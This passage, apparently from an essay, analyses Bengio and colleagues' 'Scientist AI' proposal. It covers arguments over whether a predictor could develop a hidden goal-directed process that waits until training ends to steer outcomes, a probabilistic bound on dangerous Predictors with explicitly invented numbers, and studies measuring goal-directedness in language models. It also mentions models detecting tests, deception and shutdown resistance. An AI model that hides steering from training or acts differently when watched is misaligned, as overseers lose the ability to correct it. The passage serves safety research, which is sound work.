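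One critic replied that training on fixed data would remove any process for steering outcomes. Suppose a small part of the network raises the forecast for a share from 0.3 to 0.35 to make later questions easier. On the fixed data, this adds 0.0025 to the expected loss with no offsetting gain, so training weakens that part. If training instead rewarded results after release, raising the forecast from 0.6 to 0.65 would reduce the expected loss by 0.005, and training would strengthen that part.

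The author answered that the process might never make such an error in training. While it is weak, it can't yet steer outcomes, so it predicts honestly. Once it is strong enough to steer them, it can also tell that it is in training, so it waits to act until it is too late to correct it.

The critic thought this assumed a perfect schemer from the start. Networks improve gradually, so a process that always recognises training would have to develop from one that sometimes gets it wrong. The early version would occasionally steer during training, causing errors that would weaken it. The critic conceded that this might also teach the process to hide better, but thought a network could more easily stop planning than also learn a plan for hiding.

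This is a good reply if steering grows out of many small attempts. It is weaker against the process in the five steps, where planning improves honest predictions for a long time before the network uses it for anything else. Training does not penalise planning that helps. The outcome then depends on whether the network learns to recognise training before its planning first includes steering as an option. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that AI systems can already detect when someone is testing them, and possibly when someone is training them. That evidence comes from ordinary language models, most of which were also trained with rewards.

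The two also disagreed about what repeated retraining favours. The critic proposed looking at the gap between a predictor's loss and the lowest loss any predictor could have on the same data. In the share example this gap is the penalty for misreporting, which is 0.04 for a forecast of 1 and zero for a forecast of 0.6. Making the world more predictable lowers both losses, so it doesn't close the gap. The author pointed out that a predictor could close it by filling the world with random noise, since no rival could then do better. The critic replied that training would lead away from that state, because as long as some pattern remained in the data, the predictor could reduce its current loss by learning it but not by adding noise.

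### A bound on dangerous Predictors

Bengio and colleagues try to limit the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor, whatever makes it dangerous, rather than prove that a goal-directed process can't arise inside it. A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of the harmful event, H, by more than a chosen limit, A_safe, compared with releasing no answers. Training starts from random weights and involves random steps, so each run has some probability of ending in a dangerous Predictor.

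The researchers sort Predictors into "loss bands". Each band contains every Predictor whose training loss lies in a narrow interval, such as 0.20 to 0.21. Training is supposed to move a Predictor from high-loss bands to low-loss ones, and the bound allows this. The bound restricts only what training does among Predictors with about the same loss.

Some fraction of the randomly initialised Predictors in each band is dangerous, and R_shell is the largest of these fractions. Training may make dangerous Predictors more common within a band than they were at the start. C_bad is an upper limit on how many times more common they become, in any band and at any step. The theorem is

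P(dangerous after t steps) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

To prove it, write Pₜ for probabilities after t steps and P₀ for probabilities at the start, and add up over all bands B:

Pₜ(dangerous) = Σ Pₜ(dangerous, given B) × Pₜ(B)

≤ Σ C_bad × P₀(dangerous, given B) × Pₜ(B)

≤ C_bad × R_shell × Σ Pₜ(B)

= C_bad × R_shell

The second line uses the definition of C_bad and the third uses the definition of R_shell. The last line follows because the band probabilities add up to 1.

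The following numbers are invented to show how the bound works:

| Loss band | Dangerous at the start, per million | Increase in training | Dangerous after training, per million | Share of trained Predictors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 2 | 5 times | 10 | 5% |
| Medium | 1 | 50 times | 50 | 25% |
| Low | 0.1 | 20 times | 2 | 70% |

Here R_shell is 2 in a million and C_bad is 50, so the bound is 100 in a million, or 1 in 10,000. The actual probability is 0.05 × 10 + 0.25 × 50 + 0.70 × 2 = 14.4 in a million. The bound is higher because it combines the largest starting fraction, from the high band, with the largest increase, from the medium band.

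The theorem is only algebra once one grants its premise, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. The main premise, that some finite C_bad exists, is very weak. They also assume that training never produces a Predictor that had no chance of arising at the start. In the invented example, a training process that always produced a dangerous Predictor would still satisfy the theorem. C_bad would be at least 500,000 and the bound would be at least 1, which is uninformative. Safety therefore depends on how small the two factors are. Nobody can calculate either in practice, and the paper doesn't estimate them for a real system. LawZero describes the chance of a dangerous result as "extremely small" under stated conditions, one of which is that these factors are small.

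A simpler result in the paper doesn't need C_bad. With enough computing power, the Predictor approaches the posterior, and its guarded answers become as safe as the posterior's own. The Predictor's safety then still depends on a separate assumption, that the posterior is safe behind the guardrail. The bound is meant to cover the imperfect Predictors produced during training, which include any Predictor people will use, since computing power is limited.

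### Why dangerous Predictors might be rare

The argument for a small R_shell is that serious harm needs many errors that fit together. Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, illustrated this with the game of Go. Suppose that only one move in a hundred is good enough against a decent opponent and that a win takes a hundred such moves. A random player would then win with probability 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰. Bengio proposed measuring agency by the logarithm of this probability, which comes to about 664 bits for Go.

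Bengio and colleagues make a similar calculation for a Predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. Suppose that doing severe harm to 100 healthy users would take 100 harmful replies each, and that the Predictor would have to mistakenly pass all 10,000. If it had a 1% chance of passing each reply, independently of the others, the probability of passing them all would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The researchers call this number illustrative, and their theorem doesn't assume that errors are independent.

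They also give a geometric version, which treats a Predictor's errors as an arrow in a space with a separate direction for each question. A loss band roughly fixes the arrow's length but not where it points. In an example that again uses invented numbers, the space has a million directions, and 10,000 of them matter for the harm. An arrow that points at random has on average 1% of its squared length in those 10,000. If danger requires 2%, the probability of danger is at most about 10⁻⁸⁵⁰ by their formula.

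A more detailed bound sets this rarity against three corrections. For a single band it has the form

Pₜ(dangerous, given B) ≤ exp(K + K₀ + ln N − s)

The term s measures how rare dangerous Predictors are in an idealised, neutral spread of Predictors, and is about 1,957 in the example with a million directions. N is the number of different error patterns that would cause the harm. K₀ allows for a real starting network being more likely to be dangerous than the neutral spread suggests, and K allows for anything in training that happens to point towards danger. The bound is useful only if the three corrections add up to much less than s.

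Bengio and colleagues expect K, and therefore C_bad, to be small because nothing in training rewards harm. A training program responds to things like the slope of the loss, the remaining errors and the state of its optimiser. None of these indicates whether a Predictor is dangerous, so training could favour dangerous Predictors only through an accidental correlation.

### Many errors from one cause

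These tiny probabilities depend on errors being nearly independent or pointing in random directions. A neural network's errors are neither, because the same weights produce thousands of answers. If one starting network in a million has a defect that makes it underestimate the danger in every conversation about despair, then at least one in a million makes all 10,000 errors, and the figure of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ no longer applies. Similarly, a Go player who moves at random will practically never win, but a fairly short program that searches for winning moves can find all hundred.

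Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the rarity can disappear if harmful errors lie along "flat" directions, in which Predictors can vary widely without much change in their loss. Whether they do depends on the real networks and can't be determined from the geometry.

Coordinated errors don't require a hidden goal. A Predictor that gives every statement a probability of 0.5 estimates the same risk whether an answer is released or withheld, so its guardrail never blocks anything. Its own answers would probably be harmless, but a dangerous chatbot behind such a guardrail could send any reply. The researchers point out that networks whose initial answers are near 50% rarely give a harm a probability below a small threshold. That would help a guardrail with a fixed threshold, but not one that only compares the risk of releasing an answer with the risk of withholding it.

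Untrained networks may often be close to this case. If so, most Predictors in some high-loss band could be dangerous in the chatbot example. The simple bound uses R_shell, the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band, so it would then be useless even if low-loss Predictors were very safe. The detailed bound avoids this problem by treating each band separately.

An inner optimiser is a goal-pursuing process that arises inside a trained model without anyone specifying it. A compact one is a more serious problem because it could remain accurate on most questions and make errors only where they serve its goal. Bengio and colleagues reply that harmful errors have to form a particular pattern, whether they come from an inner optimiser or from ordinary inaccuracy, and that few Predictors in a band have that pattern. But this argument counts patterns of answers, whereas training searches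 through networks. If a small planning routine can produce the whole pattern, the relevant probability is that of the routine. A routine that needs few weights also leaves the other weights free to vary, so a large share of the networks in a band might contain it.

Honest reporting benefits from the same effect if it is the more compact program. The size of R_shell therefore depends partly on the earlier comparison between an honest reporter and a planner, which the bound doesn't resolve.

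The researchers also expect the loss to expose an inner optimiser, because its errors are departures from the posterior. They require safety-related questions to have a minimum weight in the loss. Suppose these questions get 10% of the weight, there are a billion of them, and the inner optimiser answers 10,000 wrongly, with a loss of 1 for each. The average loss rises by 0.1 × 10,000/1,000,000,000, or one in a million. These numbers are invented too, but a harmful pattern can raise the loss by far too little to be noticed if the questions it affects are a tiny part of a large family.

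As a further safeguard, the Explainer proposes plain-language statements to support an answer, and the Predictor evaluates those statements. These explanations might expose an inner optimiser, but Bengio and colleagues concede that the optimiser might produce coherent explanations and still steer the answers that matter for safety.

The argument for a small C_bad has a similar weakness. Training favours general and efficient methods, and according to the forum argument, these tend to be goal-directed. If that is right, the correlation between low loss and danger is systematic, and training can make dangerous Predictors more common even if nothing rewards harm. Krueger and colleagues' Q-learning program learned to cooperate although its training gave no weight to future rewards, which is a small example of training producing a pattern that its designers had tried not to reward.

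One participant in the forum discussion of the Scientist AI proposed a thought experiment: replace gradient training with drawing networks at random until one has a low loss. This would be impractically slow, but dangerous Predictors would be exactly as common among the results as among random networks with the same loss, so C_bad would be 1 and the bound would be R_shell. The participant doubted that people would consider this method safer, and anyone who shares that doubt is doubting that R_shell is small.

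Even so, removing rewards for consequences probably helps. A defender of the proposal compared predictors with systems trained to raise a company's share price through years of rapid decisions. Such training selects directly for skill at changing the world, while training on fixed records doesn't. This is a persuasive argument that predictors are less likely to become dangerous agents, but it gives no reason to think the probability is as low as one in a million. The participant who suggested random networks added that a predictor without agency might need more computing power to reach the same ability, and that the extra power might itself produce more agency.

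### How the bound could fail a test

Bengio and colleagues propose a way to refute the claim that R_shell is small. Researchers would initialise many networks independently, train many others, and record their losses. They would then search narrow loss bands for dangerous Predictors, especially those where the trained networks' losses cluster. If they found many in one band, the claim would be wrong for that band.

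Such a search has to estimate how common dangerous Predictors are. With enough effort, an adversary can probably construct one in any band, but that doesn't show that training is likely to produce one. Low-loss bands are also hard to sample, because a network with random weights almost never predicts well. The researchers suggest borrowing sampling methods from statistical physics that can reach such rare states.

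Another proposed test of the effect of training is to take networks with similar losses, identify those that fail a proxy for danger, and check whether the slope of the loss or the state of the optimiser predicts which ones fail. A strong link would suggest that C_bad could be large.

Both tests are better at finding danger than at ruling it out. If 300 independent training runs produced no dangerous Predictor, the usual 95% confidence limit would still allow a rate of about 1%. Supporting a rate below one in a million would take about three million clean runs, each with a reliable test for danger. The researchers accept that experiments alone can't certify a small R_shell and that arguments about the structure of the networks would also be needed.

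### Measuring goals in language models

Any test of this kind needs a way to recognise goal-directed behaviour. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, developed a measure that tries to separate motivation from ability. A model can fail at a task because it lacks the skill or because it doesn't make full use of the skill it has. They define goal-directedness as

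(actual score − random score) / (score with full use of its abilities − random score)

A model that uses all its abilities scores 1, even if it performs badly, and one that does no better than chance scores 0.

In one task, a model was given three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and had to build the tallest tower it could from two of them. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but each reading had a typical error of 10%. The researchers separately tested how accurately the model could estimate the height of a single block, then simulated the towers it would build with that accuracy. As an invented example, suppose random towers average 15 centimetres, full use of the model's ability would give 17, and its actual towers average 16.4. Its goal-directedness is the 1.4 centimetres it gained over random towers divided by the 2 it could have gained, or 0.7.

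In other tasks, the goal was to build two towers of nearly equal height. In some, each action had a 20% chance of being replaced by a random one, and excerpts from Wikipedia appeared among the status reports as distractions. The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, with 30 runs for each task and number of blocks. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, often because they took too few measurements. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and the results couldn't rule out that they were fully goal-directed. Prompts meant to motivate the models helped only a little.

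The newest of these models date from early 2025 and most are older, so their scores are a poor guide to current systems. More importantly, the researchers gave each model its goal in the prompt. The experiment therefore shows how fully a model pursues an assigned goal, but not whether training to predict text gave it a goal of its own. A model with a hidden goal might even score low because it was putting its effort into that goal instead.

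A 2023 study of dialogue by Hong and colleagues, which Everitt and colleagues mention, is closer to the question. It found that language models didn't try to accomplish goals of their own or choose their words to affect how the conversation would turn out several turns later. That fits the view that predicting text doesn't by itself produce a lasting goal. But the models were much weaker than today's, and their lack of planning in conversation doesn't show how a stronger predictor would behave when its answers affect its score.

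Looking inside a model could help where behaviour is ambiguous. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines tests of an agent's actions with probes, which are meant to read information from a network's internal activity. The agent coped well with tasks that required intermediate goals and with changes to its surroundings that left the task equally hard, but irrelevant cues that looked like goals affected its behaviour. The probes found traces of longer plans and of the wider layout before the agent reasoned about a move. After it reasoned, its internal activity was more focused on the next action. A model can therefore contain longer plans that its next output doesn't show, although here too the researchers knew which goals to look for.

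Evidence of deception and resistance to shutdown in commercial models doesn't show what training on prediction alone would produce, since most of those models also learned from rewards.

A more direct experiment would train a network only on fixed records and then let its forecasts affect the events it predicts. Researchers would keep the evidence the same and vary how strongly readers react to the forecasts. They could adapt Everitt and colleagues' measure by using the honest forecast as the baseline instead of random behaviour. In the share example, the honest forecast of 0.6 has an expected loss of 0.24 and scores 0 for steering, while full steering has an expected loss of 0.20. A network that forecast 0.8 would have an expected loss of 0.22, halfway between the two, and so score 0.5. Scores near zero across many such cases would be good evidence against steering in networks of that size,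 unless the network could tell that it was in an experiment.
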